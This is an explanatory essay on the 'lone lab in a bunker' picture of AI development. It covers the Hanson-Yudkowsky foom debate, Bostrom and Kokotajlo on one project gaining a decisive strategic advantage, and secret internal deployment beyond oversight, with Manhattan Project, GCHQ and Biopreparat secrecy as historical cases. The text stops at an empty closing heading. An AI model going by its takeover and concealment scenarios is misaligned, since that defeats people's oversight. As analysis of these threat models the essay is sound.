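# The "lone lab in a bunker" picture of AI development, and why critics say it is wrong

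## What the lone-lab picture claims and where it comes from

The lone-lab picture is the claim that a small, secret and isolated group could build a transformative AI system, one that would change the world about as much as farming or industry did, before anyone else. In the popular version, a few brilliant people disappear into a bunker, as the physicists of the Manhattan Project supposedly did, and come out with a machine that nobody else can match. People who worry about advanced AI have argued over the idea since at least 2008. Critics think it gets the technology wrong because developers build on ideas shared across the field, need chips and electricity in quantities that are hard to hide, and keep losing staff to other employers.

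### The basement debate

The picture's best-known name comes from a debate in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the risks of advanced AI at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit, defended a version of the picture. Robin Hanson, an economist who had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, argued against it. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Dai and Crowley trace the dispute back to a long exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. "Foom" was the debaters' word for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

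Yudkowsky started from the mathematician I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine that designs machines better than people do could design a better one still, which could do the same again, and so on. In the transcript of his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky says he expected this to begin when a programming team, much like the ones that already existed, hit on some deep new insights. The team would combine them with what other scientists had published, work in its basement for a while and produce an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. He called this "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he admitted he had stolen from someone else, whom he didn't name.

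Hanson compared the lone lab to the lair of an old Bond villain, an island where minions have invented devices that the outside world lacks. He also cited Captain Nemo, who in the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* invents submarines, undersea cities and nuclear weapons with only a couple of helpers. Hanson said this made wonderful fiction, but that people cut off on an island don't out-innovate the rest of the world. He thought Yudkowsky had a small chance of being right, and he was glad that somebody was working on it.

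Later a member of the audience pointed out that researchers have good reasons to release partial results as they go, which ought to make progress more gradual. Yudkowsky replied that his institute would "keep all of our most important insights private" and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. Asked whether the team in the basement would then release nothing until it had the thing that was going to take over the world, he said, "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement." The room laughed, but the joke describes the arrangement quite well, because the team would draw on everyone else's published work while keeping its own private.

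Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to take over most mental work eventually, and Hanson thought the world economy might grow much faster as a result. They disagreed about whether there would be a local takeoff, meaning a rapid rise confined to a single project that leaves everyone else behind. Hanson's own account, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, gives the motion they debated, which was that whoever got to an intelligence explosion first would soon control far more of the new world than the pioneers of farming or industry had controlled of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. Hanson didn't make much of his win, since he thought contrarians usually gain votes in such debates, and 20 fewer people voted for either side the second time.

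### What goes into a frontier system

Whether the team could build a frontier system in a basement depends on what it would need to bring there. A frontier system is an AI model that is among the most capable available anywhere at the time. Today's frontier systems are large language models or descendants of them. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question or some code, into an output.

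Developers start with random parameters instead of writing them by hand, then run huge amounts of text, code and images through the model. At each step the model predicts the next fragment, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After an enormous number of steps the model can write, translate and program to some extent. Developers then train it further on worked examples, people's ratings of its answers, and tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Before the big run they usually do many small ones, because most design changes that look promising don't help, and finding this out at small scale is much cheaper.

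All this takes ideas, compute, data and skilled people. The most important ideas are algorithmic insights, which give more capability for the same amount of calculation. Compute means both that calculation and the chips that perform it. A frontier developer uses many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Data includes public text and material that companies buy or generate. Skilled people are harder to replace than an outsider might guess, because much of what they know is tacit knowledge that papers don't fully record, such as which settings make a long run fail or which early results to distrust.

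The finished model, on the other hand, is a file. A thief who copied it would have the model without doing the work of developing it, although running it for many users would still take a lot of chips.

### Three situations under one name

People use the bunker image for at least three different situations, and an argument against one of them may not touch the others.

The idea of a small isolated team comes from Yudkowsky's picture of AI built in a basement. Its fullest recent defence is Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). Byrnes accepts that language models take vast amounts of compute and research, but concludes that they are the wrong kind of AI. He expects someone to find a different learning algorithm, closer to whatever the human cortex does, and guesses that a system as capable and as fast as a person could then train from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He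 thinks getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at essentially everything) would take 0 to 30 person-years of work, compared with millions in the *AI 2027* scenario. Byrnes acknowledges that he is in a small minority. He estimates that more than 95 percent of people in AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence, and says many of them find the basement story funny. Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote, which makes it more likely that ordinary, expensive methods will reach superintelligence first, though it doesn't refute his prediction about an algorithm nobody has found.

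A large secret state project differs from a lone lab. It could have thousands of staff and a national budget, and it would be isolated only in that outsiders couldn't see in. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives states a motive in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage and describes a race for it between the free world and China. When someone at Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate asked about government secrecy, neither speaker was very worried. Yudkowsky said that what happens when governments try to develop AI "is nothing", at least so far. Hanson thought secrecy made sense in a total war, for a technology with a strong and immediate military use, but that governments otherwise tend to lose more by it than they gain.

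A large company might also keep its best model to itself. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) imagined the leading AI companies "going quiet" early in a period of accelerating progress. They would take in huge investments, or governments would nationalise them, and they would keep reading public research while hoarding their own discoveries. Outsiders would know that these companies existed and roughly what they were doing, but not how far they had got. Such a company could still use the hidden model for its own research, a practice known as internal deployment.

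Critics mostly attack the idea of a small, isolated team. Kokotajlo had often heard the objection that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and that one project can hardly produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. This argument is strong against a handful of programmers but much weaker against an organisation that already employs a large share of the world's best researchers, as people noticed at the time. One commenter under Hanson's account of the debate wrote that his arguments didn't apply to nation-states, which start with a large share of the world's research resources and are better at keeping secrets. Another named the US National Security Agency as a secretive body that gets ahead and stays ahead, and considered Google, Apple and Facebook milder examples.

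People also remember the original positions as simpler than they were. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores the debate's predictions and finds that the "recollected mythology" differs somewhat from what the two men said. The bunker image tends to leave out the reliance on published research, for example.

### Four conditions

For the lone-lab picture to come true in its full form, four things have to happen together:

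1. The team out-invents the field, so that it finds what thousands of other researchers have missed.
2. It obtains its inputs (chips, power, money, data, recruits) without anyone noticing.
3. It keeps its knowledge inside, in spite of leaks, spies and departing staff.
4. It finishes before rivals catch up.

The second and third conditions are about secrecy, and the first and fourth are about being ahead. A perfectly hidden project might be years behind, and one that everyone can see might still win, so proving that no frontier project can stay secret does not prove that no project can dominate.

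The conditions can also partly substitute for one another. Kokotajlo shows this with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate, chooses whether to publish them, and can use its private discoveries plus all public ones. Suppose nine projects make nine discoveries a year each, a tenth makes ten, and nobody publishes. Together the nine make about eight times as many discoveries as the leader, but after five years the leader has 50 to work with and each rival has only 45. Public research adds equally to everyone's stock, so it doesn't change the gap. Strong secrecy can therefore make up for a modest rate of invention, provided the rivals also keep their discoveries secret.

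Five discoveries out of fifty is a small advantage. Kokotajlo gets a bigger one by assuming that a project with more discoveries makes new ones faster, and that progress runs 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution while leaks and spying speed up only a little. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach what the front-runner has now. On his assumptions, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would matter as much as a 30-year lead in the industrial era, which he thinks would have been enough to conquer the world. He put the chance of a single project gaining that kind of power at 30 percent or more, and warned that he was arguing from historical analogy.

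How hard the conditions are to meet depends on who is trying. The small team has to meet all of them starting from nothing. A state can pay for its inputs out of a secret budget, although data centres are difficult to disguise. The large company hardly has to hide its inputs, since everyone expects it to buy chips, but it does have to hide what it has done with them.

### Bostrom's single project

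The critics in Kokotajlo's summary blame the picture on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is only partly fair to Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one project could get so far ahead that it gained a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead in technology and other resources to achieve complete world domination. He argued that this depended on how quickly AI went from human level to superintelligence. If it took hours or days, the first project would almost certainly finish before any other had begun, but if it took decades, several projects would be making the transition at once.

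He worked through one of the less obvious cases in between. Suppose the climb to superintelligence takes a year and the leader starts six months ahead. For the first nine months people do most of the work of improving the AI, and for the last three it mainly improves itself. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, doesn't reach the self-improving stage until month 15, so the leader's six-month head start may become a permanent lead.

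The leading project in this example need not be small. Bostrom thought that AI might take a very large research programme or might be within reach of a small group, and he wouldn't rule out a lone hacker. He thought a small team was more likely to take the last step if most earlier progress had been made in the open. He also distinguished the people who build a system from the people who control it, noting that the scientists who made the atomic bomb answered to the US government. Katja Grace (2014) made a similar distinction in *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group's discussion of this chapter. A participant had suggested that the United States could have used its early bombs to dominate the world. Grace replied that this was plausible, but that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and any small group involved would have found it hard to do the same.

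Bostrom wrote that AI research "requires only a personal computer" and would therefore be hard to monitor. This is still true of some theoretical work, but nobody now trains a frontier system on a personal computer.

### Who would have to be watched

If the small-team version is right, most current policy is aimed at the wrong people. Byrnes expects that once the new kind of algorithm is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing where the giant data centres are and what they are running would then help governments only marginally. The people to persuade would be researchers who play with toy models and publish the results, and he thinks regulating them is close to hopeless. Campaigns against large language models may even backfire, because those researchers can say they don't like language models either. There would also be little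 or no warning, so safety would depend on work finished beforehand and on how careful a few programmers happened to be.

If frontier systems keep needing huge amounts of compute, governments will have few people to watch. They can count chips, inspect data centres and question a handful of executives. Bostrom noted that anyone who only wants to track the leader can concentrate on the few best-resourced projects, whereas stopping all such work would take far more intrusive surveillance. Overseeing a secret state project would involve spies and treaties, because the government that would normally regulate the project is running it.

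A company with a hidden model requires a different kind of oversight. Its buildings, suppliers and staff are already visible, so counting chips would add little. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover one it keeps for its own use, so inspectors would need access to the model while it is still internal.

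## How the Manhattan Project worked and how well earlier secrets held

People who imagine a world-changing machine coming out of a bunker usually have in mind Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Los Alamos was remote and secret, and its physicists were extraordinary, but it accounted for only about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's spending, most of which went to factories.

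### Where the money and the people went

The hardest thing to get was the bomb's nuclear material. An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. Only 0.72 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that can do this in a bomb, and the rest hinders the reaction. The isotopes are chemically identical, so engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to separate them by the tiny difference in weight between their atoms. They used heat, porous barriers and magnets, passing the uranium through one plant after another until it was about 84 percent uranium-235. Reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, made a second bomb material, plutonium, from ordinary uranium. Chemists could extract plutonium because it is a different element.

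The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives the costs by site up to the end of 1945:

| Site or expense | What it was for | Millions of 1945 dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Separating isotopes with porous barriers | 512 | 27% |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Separating isotopes with magnets | 478 | 25% |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | Separating isotopes with heat | 16 | 1% |
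| Rest of Oak Ridge | Headquarters, utilities, test reactor | 183 | 10% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research | Research and development elsewhere | 70 | 4% |
| Everything else | Raw materials, heavy water, overheads | 167 | 9% |

The three separation plants took 53 percent of the total. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, puts isotope separation at about 60 percent, but that is his figure for all of Oak Ridge. He also puts the project's peak share of US GDP at about 0.05 percent in one place and 0.4 percent in two others. The larger figure is correct. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a comparison prepared for Congress, also arrives at 0.4 percent of GDP in the peak year, and 1 percent of federal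 spending.

Hardly anyone had expected the project to cost so much. In 1941 a British committee estimated that a plant making enough uranium-235 for ten bombs a year would cost $20 million. Ord points out that the American plants cost more than 40 times that. The physics was easier to predict than the engineering, and the same committee was fairly close about the size of the explosion.

Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that around 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945, or about one American in 250. The total is much higher than the peak because people kept leaving and being replaced. Hanford lost about a fifth of its construction workers every month because they were ill, had found another job, or couldn't stand the place.

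Many people came and went during the Manhattan Project, but nearly all of them knew too little to give the secret away. A photograph in Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project* shows women at Oak Ridge watching indicators and turning dials. They were steering streams of uranium ions without knowing it. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, called this kind of compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". The people who understood what they were working on were mostly among the scientists, and Ord cites an estimate of 6,000 to 10,000 scientists across the country. A researcher who leaves an AI company, by contrast, knows something about its work.

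Ord divides the work into "insight", where a talented person can suddenly move things forward, and "grind", which takes money and large numbers of ordinary workers. Only about 8 percent of the budget went on science, but no government could simply have bought more insight, because first-rate physicists were scarce, and Hitler had driven many of those in America out of Europe. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb probably couldn't have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. This gives some support to the belief that a few brilliant people can make a decisive difference, though they also needed money and many other workers. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were essential to making the bomb but couldn't have made it by themselves.

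### From a private idea to a public race

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, by his own account while crossing a road. He saw that it might make a bomb possible and told very few people. He applied for a patent the following year, and in 1936 he gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard's secret mostly held. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau also thought of a chain reaction in 1934, but he didn't publish the idea or treat it as important. Neither man could use it anyway until someone found an atom that would sustain a chain reaction, and Szilard looked for one without success.

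Then in December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms by neutrons. He published almost at once, despite his worries about the Nazi government. Physicists had been splitting uranium in their laboratories for four years without realising it. When the news reached Szilard in January 1939, he guessed that others would now think of the chain reaction, and he decided to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about it. A bad cold delayed him. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer independently worked out that a chain reaction was possible, all within about a week of one another.

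This is good evidence for the critics of the lone-lab picture. Two people had thought of the chain reaction in six years, and then three more did in about a week because fission had given them the missing piece. An idea that is easy to keep secret when it is several steps beyond what others know becomes very hard to keep secret when it is only one step beyond. A small AI team that relies on published research is in the same position, since each new paper may bring other readers closer to the team's secret.

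Szilard kept pressing for secrecy. In March 1939 he, Teller and Fermi met to decide whether to publish what they had found. Fermi was in favour, but the other two were against, and he accepted the majority's decision. Joliot-Curie's team published anyway, in *Nature* on 18 March and 22 April, and their second paper showed that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of enormous explosions. On the same day German officials held a secret meeting about fission, and a secret project in the war office followed. Ord relates such cases to what Bostrom and others call the "unilateralist's curse". If any member of a group can release something alone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about releasing it, even if all the others think it a mistake.

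Later attempts to suppress papers went better. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, which turned out to be very useful for building reactors. In May 1940, Szilard persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to hold back a paper on how to make what we now call plutonium.

Some important results did appear in print, but rivals had to be looking for them, and those who most needed them didn't notice. In 1940 an American team published its discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium. Soviet physicists found the article only three years later, after their spies had told them that plutonium mattered. The Soviets had published their own accurate measurements of graphite in *Physical Review*, a prominent American journal, but the Germans, who had measured it wrongly, seem to have missed them.

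### Leaks, silence and spies

After the war the US Army advertised the bomb as its "best-kept secret". Wellerstein (2013) considers this somewhat false in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*, even leaving aside the spies. Newspapers in the United States and abroad had printed leaks about the project, and shortly before Hiroshima many politicians and journalists in Washington knew that the Army was working on some kind of atomic super-weapon.

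The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 leaks of secret information and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943, investigators looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South who had preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. They traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

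Stopping publication could itself reveal the project. Georgii Flerov, a Soviet physicist, noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing and concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Wellerstein adds that a group of physicists in India also worked it out by paying attention, which he thinks wasn't very hard for anyone who considered the question. Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have prevented this, since it could hardly have kept publishing convincing papers by physicists who had all moved to the desert.

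The Soviet Union also had people inside. Britain's 1941 MAUD report concluded that a bomb was feasible, and John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary that September. American scientists saw the report's findings at about the same time, possibly slightly later, because the official running the small US programme had filed his copy away without showing it to them.

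Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to Los Alamos in August 1944 with the British delegation and gave the Soviets detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. David Greenglass, a machinist there, and Theodore Hall, a young physicist, also supplied information, as did George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge. Most spied out of conviction, and many were disgusted when their handlers offered them money. By one Soviet estimate, the material totaled 10,000 typewritten pages.

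How much the spying helped is less clear. Ord reports a common estimate that it saved the Soviet Union one to two years, largely because the Soviets learned about the plutonium route in 1943 instead of 1945. Wellerstein leans towards thinking they would have had a bomb at about the same time anyway. Their main problem was a shortage of good uranium ore, which stolen documents could not fix, and they didn't use the stolen information very efficiently.

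The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. It had known a great deal about the design since 1945, so it spent most of those years on construction.

Wellerstein is probably right about the timing if the Soviet Union lacked uranium and factories more than it lacked ideas, because stolen plans help a rival most when it already has the means to carry them out.

Groves knew his scientists would go home after the war and talk, so he commissioned a public account, the Smyth report, to separate what they could discuss from what would get them prosecuted. It came out on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. It covered physics at length, most of which physicists elsewhere already knew, but left out implosion (the method of detonating the plutonium bomb) and most of the difficult chemistry, metallurgy and engineering.

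The first edition mistakenly included one sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission build up and slow or stop the reaction. The editors removed it from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two line by line, noticed the gap and realised that the problem must be important.

### What the secrecy achieved

The project did keep its secret from Germany. When the bomb fell on Hiroshima, the British were holding Germany's leading nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and recording their conversations. The scientists seemed surprised by the news, and some suspected it was propaganda. There is less evidence about Japan. Wellerstein mentions accounts suggesting that Japanese scientists had suspicions, but he had seen no sign of firm knowledge.

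Most of Congress didn't know either. The Secretary of War discouraged members who asked questions or wanted to visit the sites. Stine recounts that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque while remaining "completely in the dark" about what it was for.

It is harder to say whether German ignorance of the American programme changed anything. The German army reviewed the idea of a bomb in early 1942 and decided against a major effort. Wellerstein stresses that its scientists understood a bomb was feasible, but they thought it would be expensive, risky and slow to build, and they expected the war to be over soon. Ord thinks the Germans would very likely have expanded their own programme if they had had good information about the American one.

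If he is right, the most valuable secret was that well-informed people believed a bomb would work and were paying for it. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed this, and the Soviet Union immediately expanded its programme. AI companies have no such secret about large language models, because anybody can try them. A team that had found the different kind of learning algorithm Byrnes expects might have one until it showed somebody the results.

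Many of the scientists in America had joined because they feared a Nazi bomb. Because of German secrecy, they didn't know that Germany had given up on building one in time for the war. Ord suggests that some might have stopped work if they had known.

### The mistakes that isolated teams kept

Wartime secrecy was also close to an experiment on isolation, because five countries worked on the same problem while mostly hiding their results from one another. Ord found that several of them got stuck on easily corrected errors that nobody in their programs thought to check for.

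A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more atoms. Graphite does this well if it is pure enough. British and German scientists both measured it wrongly, perhaps because their samples were impure, and ruled it out. The Americans told the British about the mistake, but nobody told the Germans, who relied on heavy water instead. The Allies repeatedly sabotaged the Norwegian plant that supplied it.

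Soviet physicists assumed that the uranium and the moderator in a reactor should be evenly mixed. They correctly calculated that such a reactor wouldn't run on natural uranium, so for about three years they believed that they would have to separate isotopes first. When spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, the Soviet team reconsidered and almost immediately found the better arrangement, with lumps of uranium spaced out in a lattice. The Americans spent two years assuming that a uranium bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have made it fizzle, until the British corrected them.

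The Manhattan Project wasn't especially isolated. It drew on British research and took in a delegation of British scientists, and Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have finished during the war without this help. But the delegation also included Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union. A lone lab would avoid the risk of a partner bringing in a spy, but it would also have no outside scientists to point out a mistake such as a wrong graphite measurement. It could still read published research, but that would help only with problems that outsiders had already written about.

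### Designing a bomb and building one

By the 1960s the United States wanted to know how much of the bomb's design was still secret. In spring 1964 Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn eventually left for other work. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry that some unknown country would be next to get the bomb.

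The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes how carefully the laboratory isolated the bomb's designers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might reveal that they were on the right track. They could have designed a simple uranium bomb much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb because it had more potential and was a more interesting problem. They had a final design after about three person-years of work.

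The design would probably have exploded, though perhaps not as its designers intended. Dobson remembered a senior colleague, James Frank, telling them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubts this and suspects a few kilotons at most. The censors removed most of the laboratory's assessment, but the surviving fragments show that its calculations disagreed with some of the designers' numbers, and that its reviewers thought the designers' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. But Frank, an experienced weapons designer who had seen the whole thing, told officials at the time that the experiment had been a success.

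Dobson and his colleagues designed a bomb but did not build one. An accompanying estimate put the reactor and processing plants needed to make the plutonium at $60 million, with another $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. Unlike the wartime scientists, the three physicists already knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on explosives and reactors. Frank put them in the top quarter of physicists with American doctorates.

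In his briefings, Frank also addressed the belief, held by many people after the war, that the secret of the bomb would fit on a few sheets of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but said most technical people would find the understanding behind them much harder to transfer. AI developers also depend on this kind of tacit knowledge.

A few good researchers can similarly work out the general design of a modern language model from published research, but building one takes much more work. A thief would do better to copy the trained model itself. It is worth more than a bomb's blueprint, because someone with the blueprint would still need to get plutonium.

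### The mathematicians who said nothing

A discovery at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is a harder case for critics of the lone-lab picture. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering it safely was a constant nuisance. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ proved that they could in principle do without a shared key, but he couldn't find a practical method.

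His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers together and publishes only the product. The sender turns the message into a number, raises it to the power of the product, divides the result by the product and sends the remainder. If the primes are 3 and 5, the published number is 15. The message 2 becomes 2 to the power of 15, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15. The recipient uses the primes to calculate which power will recover the message, in this case 3. Raising 8 to the power of 3 gives 512, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 15. An eavesdropper would have to find the primes first, which is easy for 15 but extremely slow for a number hundreds of digits long.

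The NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute to the three mathematicians, credits the factoring method to Ellis. Other accounts credit Cocks, including LinuxSecurity's *The Birth of Public-Key Cryptography by GCHQ's Pioneering Scientists*, which also suggests that GCHQ stayed silent because it didn't want to reveal how closely it was working with its American counterpart. GCHQ said nothing until December 1997. Schneier (1998) notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis had died a few days earlier.

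So a few people in a secret organisation did get ahead of the rest of the world on something that now protects most online payments. GCHQ kept the secret for 24 years after Cocks's discovery, but its lead lasted only about four. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and three researchers at MIT came up with a method very like Cocks's in 1977. According to *Whitfield Diffie*, a profile of Diffie, the two men had no idea that GCHQ had got there first. For a lone lab, the length of the lead matters more than how long the secret holds, although four years would be a very long lead in AI.

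### Biopreparat

Ellis and his colleagues needed almost no equipment, but the Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme on an industrial scale. It signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat's scientists secretly worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Including the military's own laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

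Western governments had suspicions, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But outsiders badly underestimated the size of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

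Biopreparat is the best evidence that a state can hide a large technical programme from hostile intelligence services for about fifteen years in peacetime. It is weaker evidence that a hidden programme can transform the world, since its biological weapons never decided a war or gave the Soviet Union control over anyone. It was also an arm of a superpower, so it does little to support the idea of a small team working in secret.

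### What made these secrets keepable

GCHQ had to trust only a few people, who had signed up for a lifetime of secrecy and had no product to sell. Biopreparat had to keep many more people quiet, but they lived in a closed country and couldn't resign to join a competitor. Its equipment also revealed little, because a vessel for growing vaccine bacteria looks much like one for growing anthrax, and the treaty provided for no routine inspections. The Manhattan Project had wartime censorship and a workforce that mostly wanted to help. The official history quoted by the Federation of American Scientists attributes the willingness to keep quiet largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers, more than to fear of punishment.

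Frontier AI shares some of these features. An algorithmic insight can be as small as Cocks's, and a few people can keep it secret for a while. Outsiders can see a data centre without knowing which model it runs, just as they can see a vaccine plant without knowing what it makes. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no product for anyone to take apart.

In other ways AI companies are badly placed to keep secrets. Their researchers can resign, talk to friends and work for a rival. The companies also have to show something impressive to attract customers and investors. And thousands of capable people elsewhere are working on the same problems, just as physicists were in 1939 after they heard about fission. A government AI project could restore some of the older conditions, such as security clearances and limits on travel, but researchers outside it would still have the knowledge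 they already had.

Ord expects AI secrets to leak at roughly the wartime rate. He argues that even a group with security as tight as that at Los Alamos would lose its key ideas between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Rivals would then be close behind, and the leader would have almost no time to spare for making its system safe, so researchers shouldn't leave safety until the end. He acknowledges the objection that only the Soviet Union spied so successfully, and that it could recruit from a generation of Western communists. He replies that a belief in open technology might motivate leakers in the same way, though he says this is a guess. The Soviet case also suggests that a rival may have the ideas for years before it has a finished product.

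All these examples are secrets that eventually came out. If GCHQ had stayed silent in 1997, open researchers would still seem to have made its discoveries first. Secrets that have held even longer are missing from the list, so the known cases probably make secrecy look harder than it is. Failed secret projects are often missing too, because nobody had much reason to reveal them, so it is impossible to say how often such projects succeed. The bias should be smaller for inventions as conspicuous as the bomb, which stop being secret when somebody uses them. But a lone lab would need to stay hidden only until then, and the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Germany even while Soviet spies were reading its plans.

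## Whether a small isolated team could out-invent the rest of the field

A few mathematicians at GCHQ got ahead of the world's cryptographers with one good idea. Hanson thinks a broadly capable AI will need thousands of advances, far too many for one isolated team, but Yudkowsky and Byrnes think a handful of deep ideas might be enough.

### Hanson's case for many small advances

Hanson set out his reasoning most fully in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over a great many of them. People do these tasks well because evolution has filled the brain with well-tested parts, which he calls modules. Programmers have slowly been building libraries of software modules to do some of the same work. He concludes that nobody can improve intelligence in one place, because a machine that beat people at nearly everything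 would need better versions of thousands of modules.

Hanson thinks better modules come mostly from small improvements that people make while working on practical details, with abstract theory contributing little. Progress is lumpy when a few large advances account for most of the gain. He accepts that lumps exist but thinks big ones are rare. As an AI researcher, he never saw a choice of architecture (the overall design of a system) make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices.

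Everyone else is also trying to improve their software, and they sell or share what they find. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, that helps them too. A project that shares nothing can stop others from building on its work, but it gives up income it could have spent on growing. To get far ahead of the rest of the world, it would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson couldn't see what would let one small project do that.

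He compares this with somebody in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but that person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and displaying it in the town square.

A few years later, Yudkowsky said that progress in computer Go had confirmed his side of their debate. Hanson replied that a small, secretive team can often greatly improve a single product, such as a Go program. But he compared an AI that could do almost any mental work to a nation, which needs so many different things that closing its borders to new ideas would badly hurt it. He asked anyone who thought AI was an exception to compile a dataset of software projects and show that some had unusually large and general advances.

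This argument depends on the claim that broad ability has to come from many separately improved parts. Language models have made that doubtful. Developers use one training method to produce a model that can translate, program and answer legal questions, so a better method improves all of these at once.

### LeCun and Christiano

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar objection in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He dismissed the Hollywood idea "that somehow somebody is going to discover the secret to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI) and then turn on a machine. He said the arrival of AGI wouldn't be an event. Machines would have to learn how the world works from video, remember a great deal, reason, and plan at several levels of detail, and somebody would then have to get these abilities working together. He expected to see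 systems about as clever as a cat before any as clever as a person, with "lots of different people" doing the work.

Like Byrnes, LeCun was betting on a different kind of system from today's language models and thought a few breakthroughs were still missing. But he described people at Meta, DeepMind and Berkeley all working towards them and publishing as they went. So someone can believe that AI needs a breakthrough without expecting a lone lab to make it. LeCun also thought human-level AI was at least a decade away. Progress since then makes that estimate look too long, but fast progress can still be spread across many groups.

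Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the full version, so somebody will probably make it first. A slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already change the world a great deal. Whoever built the full version would then be competing with people who had something nearly as good.

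He also considered common reasons for expecting a sudden jump. Some people think AGI depends on a "secret sauce", and he asked why it should. Others expect AI to improve radically once it becomes general enough, and he replied that AI would probably pass that point well before it could transform the world.

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano has replaced Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress, yet he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

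### Yudkowsky's reply

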